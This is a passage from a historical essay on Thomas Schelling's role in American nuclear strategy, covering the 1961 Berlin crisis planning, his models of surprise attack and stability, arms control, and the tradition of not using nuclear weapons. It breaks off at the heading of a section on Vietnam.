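Kennedy read Schelling's argument in the middle of the crisis and took it seriously, which is rare for any academic's work. But "deep impression" is Bundy's phrase, and it is unclear from it what impressed the president. It may have been the logic, or the thought that a sensible man was proposing to explode a nuclear weapon in Russia as a way of communicating with the Soviets. Bundy also had a use for the paper, because he was already unhappy with the war plans and an intelligent outsider's argument might help him get the Pentagon to act.

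### Acheson's report

Kennedy already had a tougher and much fuller plan. In March he had asked Dean Acheson, Truman's last secretary of state, to study Berlin, and Nitze wrote much of the resulting report for Acheson. *Report by Dean Acheson* called the dispute a "conflict of wills" that had little to do with the city itself. Acheson thought negotiating would be worse than useless until the United States had won that conflict.

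American nuclear strength, he reasoned, had not declined in the past two years. If Khrushchev was now more willing to interfere with Berlin, he must have come to doubt that the Americans would fight. Neither another threat, which Khrushchev would also disbelieve, nor sending a few vehicles down the autobahn would help. The East German guards could wave the vehicles through and keep controlling all other traffic, or they could turn them back. If the United States then went to nuclear war, it would do so without having had the benefit of the deterrent, which Acheson called "the worst of both worlds".

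Acheson wanted preparations that were expensive and real. He wanted the government to reinforce its divisions in Europe, ready its reserves, prepare to turn Soviet-bloc ships back to port, and plan to cut off trade. He also wanted tighter control of the nuclear warheads in Europe, so that no ally or junior commander could fire one during the fighting. Before any of this, Kennedy had to decide in secret that he would accept nuclear war rather than give in. Otherwise the programme would be a bluff, and Acheson thought it "pure self-deception" to describe the bluff as a calculated risk, since nobody could calculate it.

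Schelling and Acheson agreed that Berlin was a test of resolve, and Acheson's costly preparations are close to what Schelling meant by commitment. They disagreed about what nuclear weapons could do once fighting began. Acheson held that using them would mean they had failed as a deterrent, while Schelling thought the first few used could still deter whatever might come next.

Acheson got more of what he wanted that summer. In his broadcast of 25 July, Kennedy asked for about $3.2 billion in extra defence spending. He also sent more troops to Europe, but refused to declare the national emergency that Acheson and Nitze had urged. On 13 August East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, and even Nitze thought it too dangerous to knock the barriers down.

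### Kaysen's first strike and Nitze's objection

Kaysen, Bundy's colleague at the White House, disliked SIOP-62 as much as Bundy did. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, dated 5 September, he suggested that the ideas behind the plan might not suit a war that began over Berlin. He proposed a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. According to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), Kaysen hoped that sparing Soviet cities would encourage the Soviet government to spare American ones, and would weaken "the irrational urge for revenge".

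Kaysen proposed using nuclear weapons to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, whereas Schelling proposed leaving that ability intact and trying to frighten the leaders who controlled it.

On 19 September General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, gave the president a summary of Kaysen's study and sent questions to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He asked whether an attack could leave out the cities, China or Eastern Europe, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and what would happen if the warning that set off the war was false. At the White House the next day, General Power of the Strategic Air Command said he did not believe the latest intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had only about twenty launching pads for intercontinental missiles. He advised striking first if atomic war became inevitable, once the key targets had been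 found. Lemnitzer replied on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence" and that more flexible plans would have to wait for forces able to survive an attack. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's plan, leaving Kennedy with only the massive attack.

Nitze objected to the kind of strike Schelling proposed, though not to striking first. He called such an exchange "kind of a mug's game" because he expected it to escalate. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. Sooner or later, someone would seek the advantage of an all-out first strike.

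Some invented figures illustrate how Schelling and Nitze disagreed. Suppose that each volley carries a one-in-ten chance that the side receiving it will reply with everything it has. After three volleys, the chance of general war is about 27 per cent. In Schelling's theory, this growing danger should make one side stop. But on Nitze's reasoning, the risk per volley would also rise, because as the volleys got larger, each side would have more reason to fear an all-out attack and to strike first. If the chances were 10, 20 and 40 per cent, the total after three volleys would be about 57 per cent.

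The state of nuclear forces in 1961 supports Nitze's view. Lemnitzer told Kennedy in late September that Soviet crews on alert with fuelled missiles could launch within five to ten minutes, but that unfuelled missiles with cold equipment might take up to three hours. A government with only a few such missiles could lose most of them in a surprise attack, so it had a strong reason to fire early in any nuclear exchange, and the Americans had a reason to prevent this. Bargaining by single detonations would be safer between two countries whose weapons were sure to survive an attack. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds that Soviet commanders might have mistaken a demonstration for the start of a much larger attack.

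Nitze's answer was no easier to carry out. It required a president to start a nuclear war against the Soviet homeland over access to a road, and Schelling thought Soviet leaders would not believe a threat to do that.

### The games at Camp David

Schelling spent much of that summer designing a war game about Berlin. He and his partner in the project, the economist Alan Ferguson, described it to a group of scholars at Harvard in November 1988, and Gould (2003) published the transcript in *Living in the Question*. RAND already played games about limited war, but it fixed the limits in advance. Schelling thought the most interesting thing about the Korean War was how the two sides had discovered the limits as they fought, and he wanted players to do the same. He had tried the format at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a crisis in Iran, and Walt Rostow had taken part. Over dinner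 in Washington on 4 July 1961, the day before the date on Schelling's paper, Rostow and Charles Hitch of the Pentagon decided that somebody should run such a game about Berlin.

Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, including Kaysen, played at Camp David from Friday evening to Sunday evening. Most ranked around deputy assistant secretary. A blue team made decisions for the United States and a red team, also American, made them for the Soviet Union. Each team had five to eight members and a chairman whose main job was to get them to agree. The players did not act the parts of particular leaders. After about four hours, each team handed its decisions to a control group, which worked out where the two sets of moves would have led a day or two later, added complications, and gave both teams the new situation. They repeated this three to five times. At the end,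 each team read the other's papers.

Schelling had never seen people so caught up in an imaginary situation, yet he and Ferguson could not get a war started. Every crisis "damped down", and the control group had to invent accidents and garbled messages to keep the players occupied past Saturday noon. Schelling and Ferguson had wanted to learn how the Strategic Air Command would behave in a crisis, and had even asked its officers in Omaha whether they might launch half the bombers on a doubtful alarm, but the games never came close to involving them. Ferguson could not recall anybody asking whether to "do something with nuclear weapons now". He thought American nuclear superiority inhibited the blue team as much as the red one, because both were afraid of starting an escalation and had no idea where it would end.

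The Harvard group was not sure what to make of this. Ash Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, suggested that timing was the cause. The players' toughest moves took days to unfold, while their milder ones were visible at once, so each team looked conciliatory even when it felt tough. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann said that Schelling had persuaded him not to let Americans play Soviets. Schelling replied that the red players were revealing what they really thought. Senior officials gave speeches about Soviet aggression, but when they had to make the moves themselves, they did not believe that a sensible Soviet leader would be so bold.

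Speaking twenty-seven years after the event, Schelling was not quite consistent about how far nuclear weapons explained the players' caution. He told the group that without nuclear weapons the players would probably have had "some conflagration", because the "nuclear phobia was pretty rampant" in Washington. Later in the same session he said the players feared casualties of a million or so, and that it made little difference whether nuclear or conventional weapons caused them.

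The games did not test the proposal in his July paper directly, because no team reached the situation it addressed, in which Soviet forces had beaten an American column. But they cast doubt on whether the two sides would understand each other's signals. Each team worked out carefully how its moves would look to the other side and was far too confident that the other side would understand them. Much of what a team put into a plan to affect perceptions, Schelling said, "is going to be missed completely". The players were Americans interpreting other Americans' moves over a quiet weekend. Soviet leaders would have had to recognize both resolve and restraint in a nuclear explosion within minutes, which would have been much harder.

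It is hard to say what reached the top of the government from Camp David. Schelling gave no briefings beyond the closing discussions, though he assumed that the players told their superiors. He also recalled that about a thousand copies of one of his papers, on risk-taking in Europe, circulated as a kind of "McNamara Bible", and that he recognised some of it in McNamara's Ann Arbor speech, especially in the passages on central control of nuclear weapons. But Kaufmann drafted that speech, and he is unlikely to have needed Schelling's paper to persuade him of central control.

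### The guidance of October 1961

By October the Pentagon had produced the kind of plan Bundy had asked for. Nitze led the work on it, and it was nicknamed "Poodle Blanket". It listed military and other responses to a blocked road in order of severity, under four Roman numerals. On 10 October Kennedy discussed it with his advisers. He asked whether there was much chance of taking the first two nuclear steps, IV A and IV B, without leading to IV C, general nuclear war. Nitze replied that the smaller steps would greatly increase the Soviet temptation to launch an all-out strike. He said the United States should therefore "consider most seriously the option of an initial strategic strike of our own", after which it could "in some real sense be victorious". McNamara, his superior, disagreed in front of the president.

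Kennedy kept the smaller steps. He sent General Norstad, the NATO commander, an outline of the sequence with a letter dated 20 October 1961, and on 23 October he approved the paper as National Security Action Memorandum 109 (NSAM 109), "U.S. Policy on Military Actions in a Berlin Conflict". The sequence began with a small probe, moved to economic and diplomatic pressure while NATO reinforced its armies, and then to air action, larger ground operations and measures at sea. The nuclear steps came last. Step IV A was "selective nuclear attacks", mainly to demonstrate the will to use nuclear weapons, and step IV B was limited use on the battlefield. NSAM 109 also warns, much as Nitze did, that a limited nuclear attack might bring a reply in kind or an unrestrained preemptive attack.

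American policy for a Berlin war therefore included nuclear use as a demonstration, three and a half months after Schelling had proposed it. In the letter, Kennedy asked Norstad to explain "with particularity" how he would control the weapons in IV A and IV B, which suggests that Kennedy took these seriously as stages between conventional war and general nuclear war.

The guidance also remained in use after the immediate crisis. That October, NATO (1961) told its military authorities to prepare a "catalogue of plans" from which political leaders could choose, so that pressure would rise by degrees and make the Soviet Union aware of the danger of general war. In a White House letter of 5 December 1961, Kennedy still treated the American document as the basic position paper. Bundy sent him a later version, the "Preferred Sequence of Military Actions", for approval. Bundy's *Memorandum From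 the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* recorded that State, Defense and the Joint Chiefs had agreed on it but that Norstad still objected.

### How much of it was Schelling's

Schelling undoubtedly had access to Kennedy, and it continued. In October 1962 he produced a report on strategic developments over the next decade for an official study group, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear energy matters* (1962) lists the report among Kennedy's national security files. But such access was not especially rare. Kennedy liked to collect opinions, and *Living in the Question* (Gould, 2004) notes that he called at least twenty-five people to a single meeting on Berlin in July 1961.

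The case that Kennedy adopted Schelling's recommendation is only moderately good. IV A closely resembles it, but Kennedy placed it next to battlefield use, which Schelling had argued against. Kennedy's letter does not mention Schelling, and no known document connects him with the wording of IV A. *America's Cold Warrior* makes the connection in passing, describing a limited strike meant to signal restraint as one of Schelling's suggestions. The connection is plausible because Schelling had worked with Nitze's office, Bundy had passed Schelling's paper to Kennedy as a reason to set the Pentagon to work, and the Pentagon then came back with a demonstration strike on its list.

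Others could have put it there without him. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago had proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb on a desert or a barren island before using it on Japan. By 1961 limited nuclear war was a standard subject at RAND and at NATO headquarters, and anyone asked for an option between a lost battle and SIOP-62 would probably have suggested a limited use of nuclear weapons. The most Schelling-like passage in the October letter, where Kennedy told Norstad that the Soviet Union would not believe the nuclear threat until it saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level, could also have come from other sources. The CIA estimate just above Schelling's paper in Bundy's bundle had concluded that a conventional build-up would make the nuclear deterrent more credible, and Acheson had recommended the build-up too.

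Schelling may have helped to persuade Kennedy that he needed a step between conventional defeat and general war. Bundy and Kaysen were pressing the same point inside the White House, and Kennedy's question on 10 October shows that he still doubted whether such a step would hold. The idea had no effect on the outcome of the crisis. Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline on 17 October, six days before Kennedy approved NSAM 109. On 27 October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in central Berlin. They pulled back the next day, and Kennedy never had to choose among the options under NSAM 109's fourth numeral.

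## Surprise attack, arms control and the case against using nuclear weapons

Schelling's work on arms control began with the problem of a war that could start almost without notice, because one government attacked only out of fear that the other was about to. He described the problem in the spring of 1958, while on leave from Yale in London, in a RAND paper titled *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other is about to, or that the other expects him to, and the man who fires first is more likely to live.

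### Striking first out of fear

Suppose two nuclear powers both want peace, and each assigns the following invented values to the ways a war might begin. Forces are "protected" if most would survive a surprise attack.

| | Unprotected forces | Protected forces |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Striking first | −40 | −70 |
| Being struck first | −100 | −75 |
| Both striking at once | −70 | −72 |
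| Attacking pays if the other side's chance of attacking is above | 57% | 96% |

If the other side attacks with probability *p*, a government with unprotected forces loses 100*p* on average by waiting. If it attacks, it loses 70 if the other side attacks too and 40 if only the government attacks, an average of 40 + 30*p*. Attacking therefore brings the smaller average loss once *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent, even for a government that would much rather have peace.

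If both sides then put their missiles in submarines and underground silos, an attacker can no longer prevent retaliation, and the advantage of going first nearly disappears. The expected loss is now 75*p* from waiting and 70 + 2*p* from attacking, so attacking is better only if *p* is above 70/73, or about 96 per cent. A false alarm that convinced a government that an attack was 80 per cent likely would have given it reason to strike before the missiles were protected, but would give it reason to wait afterwards.

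Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could reinforce each other, so that a small temptation to strike grew as each side thought about what the other was thinking. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) retraces his reasoning. Schelling first gave each side a fixed chance of attacking against its better judgment, through madness or a mistake. With the unprotected forces in the table, if that chance is 20 per cent on each side, both governments choose to wait and the danger does not grow. If it is 60 per cent on one side, the other should strike first. The first side can work this out, so both attack for certain. Schelling had expected fear to increase the danger by degrees, but in this model it either added nothing or made war certain.

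Schelling found the spiral he was looking for in a second model, which dealt with warning radar. A radar crew may mistake a bomber for a seagull, or the reverse. If a government makes its warning system quicker to report an attack, it also gets more false alarms and is more likely to start a war by mistake. The other government sees this danger and makes its own system more sensitive.

Suppose each side answers a one-point rise in the other's chance of mistaken attack with a half-point rise in its own. An accident pushes side A's chance up by one point. Side B's then rises by half a point, A's by another quarter, B's by an eighth, and so on. The process dies out with A's chance about 1.33 points higher than at the start and B's about 0.67. But if each side answers one point with 1.2 points, each step is larger than the last, and the chances climb towards war. Whether the process dies out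 depends on whether the product of the two responses is less than one. Schelling called a system stable if it settles down and explosive if it does not.

Even in a stable system, both governments would be safer if both made their radar less sensitive. Schelling saw that they would have trouble keeping such an agreement, because neither could check what the other had told its officers to do about an unclear radar signal.

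By December 1958 Schelling was at RAND and had turned to practical questions. In a paper he wrote there, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he reached conclusions that most supporters of disarmament found perverse. He argued that a weapon that could only kill civilians was less dangerous to peace than one accurate enough to destroy missiles, because its owner had no reason to use it first. He also thought that Americans should be glad if the Soviet Union acquired undetectable submarines, and that although the American navy had to look for a way to detect them, everyone else might hope it failed.

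Small forces could also be less safe than large ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to reduce them to 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it has 800, about 2,400. A government that secretly built 300 extra missiles would gain a great deal under a treaty that allowed 200 and very little under one that allowed 800. Schelling concluded that fewer weapons did not necessarily mean less danger, though he did not think this simple calculation justified an arms race.

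### The Geneva conference and *Dr. Strangelove*

Governments were already discussing surprise attack. In July 1958 the Soviet Union accepted Eisenhower's proposal for a conference of experts on the subject, which met in Geneva that November and December. The Americans wanted to discuss inspection and warning as technical problems, while the Soviet delegation wanted to discuss troops and bases in Europe. The conference ended without an agreement.

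RAND wrote background papers for the American delegation and supplied some of its staff. Wohlstetter helped direct this work, and the magazine editors who introduced a reprint of his *The Delicate Balance of Terror* noted that he had advised the delegation. Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND that spring, so people preparing for Geneva may well have read it, but Wilson gives Schelling no role in the conference. In a 2013 foreword quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling recalled the conference and the 1957 Gaither report and said that he had been "brought up on" the stability of deterrence. His account simplified the order of events, since he wrote his own paper on stability months before the conference met.

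The talks gave Schelling a new way to present arms control. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, which the journal Daedalus published in 1960 and again in 2005, he pointed out that measures against surprise attack were "compatible with a national military policy, not a renunciation of it". He hoped the armed services might come to support them for that reason.

The same year, Schelling (1960) wrote about the subject for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. He began with novels, because novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. The one he admired was Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union on his own authority. Schelling thought it "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start".

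He went on to argue that decisions to attack cause wars, and that accidents can only prompt those decisions. A government deciding in a hurry compares starting a war both with peace and with suffering the attack it fears is coming. The United States therefore gained little by being able to strike first, since in a crisis that ability might frighten Soviet leaders into attacking. He also distinguished the chance of an accident from the chance that an accident would lead to war. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more crashes, but a government that knew some of its bombers were safe could take longer to find out what had happened.

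Stanley Kubrick turned *Red Alert* into the film comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). Jervis (2016), a political scientist whose early career Schelling had supported, reports in his memoir *Thomas C. Schelling* that Schelling advised Kubrick on the film. Later writers often add that Kubrick discovered the novel through Schelling's article. That is possible, because a London newspaper reprinted the article, but in another account Alastair Buchan, head of the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, recommended the book to Kubrick.

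### Arms control in Washington, 1961–1972

In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling and Halperin defined arms control broadly, as any military cooperation between possible enemies that made war less likely, less destructive if it came, or less expensive to prepare for. It included informal restraint as well as treaties, and did not require either side to give up weapons. They wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union were "to some extent trapped by our military technology", and thought that the weapons themselves might cause a war neither country wanted.

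Jervis credits Schelling and his colleagues with moving American policy from disarmament to arms control. The book did reach the right people, but official policy changed more slowly than Jervis implies. In September 1961, eight months after his inauguration, Kennedy presented the United Nations with a plan for general and complete disarmament. The agency he created that month had both arms control and disarmament in its name. Kennedy may not have expected much from the plan, but officially his government had not yet chosen between disarmament and arms control.

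During the Cuban missile crisis, a message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, soon known as the hotline. The Soviet premier used it when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967.

Accounts of the hotline often name Schelling as an originator, and he has a fair claim to be one of them. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* he wanted each side to be able to tell the other immediately that an accident had happened and ask it to wait until the situation was clear. He also foresaw that if both countries put their forces on full alert, neither would dare stand down first, so they would need a quick way to agree to do it together. In May 1961 a panel known by Schelling's name reported on accidental war to John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. According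 to Epicenter, Schelling told Atkinson in 2005 that his talks with the officers in charge of American nuclear forces had shown him the value of instant communication with the Kremlin.

Other people proposed a direct line at about the same time. Jess Gorkin, editor of the Sunday magazine Parade, campaigned for one in 1960 and lobbied both presidential candidates, and Gerard Smith proposed one inside the State Department. The communication delays of October 1962 probably did more than any of them to get it built. Schelling had access to officials, and the government adopted something he had recommended, but it would very likely have done so without him.

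**The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.** Schelling's theory implies that defending cities against missiles increases the reward for striking first, whereas defending missile silos reduces it. Suppose A can destroy 800 of B's 1,000 missiles in a surprise attack, and A also has a defence that can stop 200. That defence could stop every missile B had left after A's attack, but if B struck first with all 1,000, at least 800 would get through.

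In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* calls the idea of strategic stability arguably the treaty's "intellectual architecture". The treaty closely matches the idea, and by the late 1960s McNamara was making the argument against missile defences to Soviet leaders, who at first found the objection bizarre.

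Nixon signed the treaty but did not accept its theory. The essay reports from declassified records that he wanted nuclear superiority and thought America would do better in a crisis if it looked reckless. Kissinger told officials that, in his reading of history, all crises came from political conditions and not from arms races. Nixon had more ordinary reasons to sign. The American antimissile system was expensive and might not work, and in 1969 it had survived in the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. Nixon bargained away something Congress might have taken from him. The essay offers no document that connects Schelling with the negotiations. He may still have influenced them by helping to make the argument so familiar that officials could use it without thinking of him. That is plausible but hard to prove by the standards set out at the start.

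The treaty also did not make the two arsenals as stable as the theory recommended. The United States went on to buy the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, both accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile aimed at Western Europe. The SS-20 was hard to destroy because it was mobile, so it met one of the tests of stability that American negotiators had proposed, but it still set off one of the worst political crises in NATO's history.

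### Where Schelling got "stability"

Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that Schelling got the idea of stability from his training as an economist. Strategists have generally supposed instead that the idea follows from the logic of deterrence, and that anyone who thinks hard about nuclear weapons will see that both sides are safer if their weapons can survive an attack.

In the 1940s Schelling studied how a country's total income rises and falls, using models based on John Maynard Keynes's work. In the simplest model, a firm spends an extra dollar on a new building. The people who receive the dollar spend part of it, the people who receive that part spend some of it, and so on. If everyone spends half of what they receive, total income rises by two dollars and then stops. If everyone spent more than they received, it would rise without limit. Economists called the total rise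 in income from each extra dollar the multiplier, and a model was stable if its multiplier was finite. The arithmetic is the same as in the radar example, with spending in place of fear.

Schelling's models of the economy and of surprise attack share language as well as arithmetic. In 1946 he described an economic system without a finite multiplier as "explosive". In 1958 he called his model of surprise attack "a simple dynamic 'multiplier' system", which might be stable or explosive. He tested both by checking whether one curve crossed another from below. He had used this kind of graph so much that the economist Paul Samuelson had named one after him.

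Wilson also traces how the word "stability" spread. Wohlstetter and his colleagues had urged the Air Force for years to protect its bombers without using the word. It appears in Wohlstetter's speaking notes from May 1958, a month after Schelling's paper reached RAND. That September Wohlstetter pencilled "The balance is unstable" into a draft, crossed out the last word, and then wrote that it took ingenuity to devise "a stable equilibrium". Schelling wrote his first paper apparently without knowing about RAND's work on forces that could survive an attack, and learned of that work from Wohlstetter's circle in the autumn. By 1960 Kaufmann, Brodie and Kissinger were all using the term. In Wilson's account, they attached a new scientific word to a policy that some of them had already chosen.

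Schelling never accepted the connection with economics, although Wilson put it to him. The parallels are close enough to be convincing anyway, since people often don't notice where their habits of thought come from. Wilson is less persuasive when he plays down game theory. In the version of the paper printed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling also called his first model, the ordinary game, "stable" or "unstable" depending on whether the chance of an irrational attack was below the critical level. In a footnote there, he shows that a country may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its enemy. This argument is close to the case for secure forces and doesn't require a multiplier. Wilson himself notes that at least one physicist was writing about a stable nuclear balance by 1956.

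The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The thresholds of 57 and 96 per cent depend on the values in the table, not on Keynes. Wilson's point about confidence is more damaging. Economists could at least compare their models with statistics, and many of those models failed in the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together. Nobody has ever measured how much one government's fear of attack rises when the other's does, so strategists who called a missile "stabilizing" were describing a judgment about Soviet psychology in engineering terms.

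### Whether arms control shut out disarmament

Wilson (2025), in *Strange Stability*, extends the argument from one man's mathematics to the scientists and scholars who advised the American government on arms control. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson says that these advisers represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, and did not deserve their reputation as independent minds who restrained the arms race from inside. He says they used the idea of stability flexibly and sometimes inconsistently to defend policies they wanted for other reasons, and always recommended more research on better weapons, whatever else they advised. Matias (2026), in a review also titled *Strange Stability*, highlights Wilson's phrase for this, the "doctrine of development without deployment",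 which let an adviser oppose putting a weapon into service and still support the laboratories that designed it. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* stresses the money, since some of the scientists who warned the public about the arms race were also developing its weapons.

Wilson's second charge is that these advisers made disarmament look foolish. They argued that nobody could verify it and that it would be unstable, because no treaty could erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb and the first country to rearm would have an enormous advantage. Wilson observes that this argument was very convenient for the organisations the advisers represented.

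Schelling made the same argument and held to it all his life. Jervis remembers him nearly losing his temper when they discussed Kissinger's late conversion to abolishing nuclear weapons. Schelling thought that after abolition, every former nuclear power would know that the others could rebuild, and would have a strong incentive to build and strike first. His missile arithmetic supports the same conclusion, since ten hidden missiles that hardly matter to a country with 800 matter a great deal to a country with none.

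The usual defence of the arms controllers is that they dealt with the world as it was. By 1960 both countries had thermonuclear weapons and deeply distrusted each other, so a workable agreement to avoid accidents was more useful than a disarmament plan that could not be carried out. "I wanted deterrence to work, in both directions", Schelling told Atkinson, and he felt no need to apologise for it. Jervis adds that the critics failed to notice how often they agreed with Schelling, whose theory gave no support to the pursuit of nuclear superiority and required strategists to see the situation as their opponents did.

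Wilson's documents on who paid whom damage the picture of disinterested advisers, but they cannot show that the advice was wrong. A man paid by a missile company may still be right that disarmament is hard to verify. It is also doubtful that arms controllers stopped disarmament. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament, but could not agree on whether inspectors could count the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet government refused that kind of inspection for its own reasons.

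Wilson's phrase partly fits the 1972 treaty, which tightly restricted deployment and let research continue. But the treaty also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space, which a lobby for research is unlikely to have wanted. Wilson's charge also fits Schelling imperfectly. He was an economist with no weapon to sell, and his preference for missile submarines did not help the Air Force, RAND's main source of funds. A milder version of the charge fits him better. He worked among people who took the arsenals for granted, and he put far more effort into showing why disarmament might be dangerous than into asking how to make it safe.

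### Urging stability and risk at once

In the same few years, Schelling told governments to make nuclear war less likely and explained how to profit from making it more likely. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin's 2026 essay in the Texas National Security Review, makes this charge most forcefully. *Strategy and Arms Control* advised the United States and the Soviet Union to accept that they could destroy each other and to reduce the risk of accidental war, while *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence* advised them to exploit that risk. Schelling sent Kennedy his paper on Berlin, with its demonstration strike, within months of publishing the book on arms control.

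Other leading strategists of the period were like Schelling in this. Gavin quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's remark that "the same people were attracted to both approaches, often at the same time". Jervis, who admired Schelling, had noticed in 1993 that his writing on arms control discussed the need to reassure an enemy, while his writing on deterrence discussed the need never to look weak.

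Schelling addressed this difficulty at the end of his chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that a small nuclear strike is safer to make when neither side can disarm the other, because the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of an all-out attack and less likely to gain by replying with an all-out attack of its own. Suppose a limited strike leads the victim to put the chance of an all-out attack at 70 per cent. According to the table at the start of this discussion, the victim should launch at once if its forces are unprotected but wait if they are protected. On this view, stability makes a controlled use of risk possible.

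Wilson thinks Schelling's economics had prepared him to believe this. In 1949 Schelling had argued that a government might cure unemployment by suddenly and deliberately raising prices. Things would get worse at first, and then the economy would settle down with everyone in work. Wilson compares a risky threat to that kind of shock. Schelling could recommend such a threat because he trusted the system to recover.

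The answer is coherent but has two weaknesses. First, it did not apply to Berlin in 1961, when Schelling gave his most dangerous advice, because the few Soviet missiles were so exposed that the situation was much nearer to the first column of the table than to the second. Second, if it is right, brinkmanship becomes less useful as forces become safer. An opponent who knows that a crisis will probably not get out of control has less reason to give way, so a government that wants to frighten him must do something more extreme. Schelling admitted that limited wars of all kinds might become less inhibited once all-out surprise attack was no longer possible. Others later called this the stability–instability paradox.

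Gavin traces the contradiction more to American foreign policy than to Schelling's logic. A country that wanted only to protect itself could have accepted mutual vulnerability. But the United States had also promised to defend West Germany, partly to keep it from wanting its own bomb, and the promise was believable only if Washington seemed willing to run nuclear risks for it. Schelling's two bodies of work reflect two goals, stability and influence, that American governments could not fully achieve together. This means he was not simply confused, but it doesn't help a president who has to choose between them, and Schelling seldom said how much stability he would give up for how much influence.

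Gavin also doubts that the danger was real. Schelling's generation thought that railway timetables and mobilisation plans had dragged Europe into war in 1914, and that Pearl Harbor had come without warning. Most historians now think governments chose war in 1914, and American leaders knew in 1941 that war with Japan was likely, though they did not expect it to begin in Hawaii. The correction is fair, but no government before 1945 had to decide within half an hour whether to launch its weapons or lose them, so we can't learn much about that choice from the older cases. Gavin's argument about Berlin is stronger. The crisis faded in 1963, when the superpowers reached an understanding that West Germany would have no nuclear weapons and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. The United States still had a large nuclear advantage at the time, so the settlement did not depend on a stable balance.

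### The tradition of not using nuclear weapons

Schelling's argument that has held up best is in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He thought enemies could recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit without talking. He argued that this limit had force because everyone expected even the smallest nuclear weapons to be treated differently from other weapons, and that this expectation had grown stronger each time a government fought without them.

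If the restraint rests on expectation, a single use could end it, since no one could count on it in the next war. A government considering using nuclear weapons to defend an island such as Quemoy should therefore worry more about the precedent than about the island. Its enemy would be thinking about precedent too, and might reply with a nuclear weapon simply to avoid accepting that only one side was allowed to use them. Governments could also strengthen or weaken the restraint through what they said and did. Schelling thought that even discussing a ban on nuclear tests would strengthen it, and that using nuclear explosives to dig canals would weaken it.

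In 1960 he set this out almost neutrally, telling readers who wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons to start eroding the tradition at once. A year later, in the Berlin paper, he was ready to break it himself. In *Arms and Influence* he discussed using small nuclear weapons to coerce China. He valued the tradition at that stage, but thought the issues in such a war might be serious enough to justify "the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions".

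By the end of his life, Schelling had become an advocate against using nuclear weapons. In his Nobel lecture in Stockholm, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) said, "We have enjoyed sixty years without nuclear weapons exploded in anger." He recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers disarmed, and that nobody had seemed to find this extravagant.

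Schelling traced the tradition of not using nuclear weapons, beginning with officials who had resisted it. In the 1950s Dulles complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, and Eisenhower's government declared that it would treat nuclear weapons as conventional. Johnson disagreed in 1964, as Peter Levine recounts in a summary of Schelling's lecture. "Make no mistake, there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", Johnson said, and he counted nineteen "peril-filled years" in which no nation had used one. Schelling then listed later leaders who had held back. Golda Meir did not use nuclear weapons in 1973 against Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal into open desert, Margaret Thatcher did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them.

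None of these opponents could have answered with nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation in kind does not easily explain the restraint. These cases are therefore better evidence for a tradition than forty years of peace between the superpowers, which deterrence alone might explain. They are still not conclusive. A nuclear attack might have lost Israel the American support it depended on, and guerrillas scattered through Afghan valleys offered few targets worth a nuclear weapon. A leader who sees no military use for the bomb may also refrain without a tradition having to stop him.

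Schelling's contribution to the tradition of not using nuclear weapons was to explain why it held for very small weapons as well as large ones, and why a policy of using just a few would put all of it at risk. He did not create the tradition. Truman had already refused to use atomic weapons in Korea, and Dulles was talking about the need to "remove the taboo" several years before Schelling published anything on the subject. No record ties Johnson's speech to Schelling either.

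In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Schelling asked whether Iran, North Korea or a terrorist group that acquired the bomb would feel the same inhibition against using it. He suggested that this would depend partly on whether the United States treated the inhibition as "an asset to be cherished, enhanced, and protected", or tried, as Dulles had, to get rid of it.

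## Vietnam: graduated bombing and Schelling's share in it, 1964–1970

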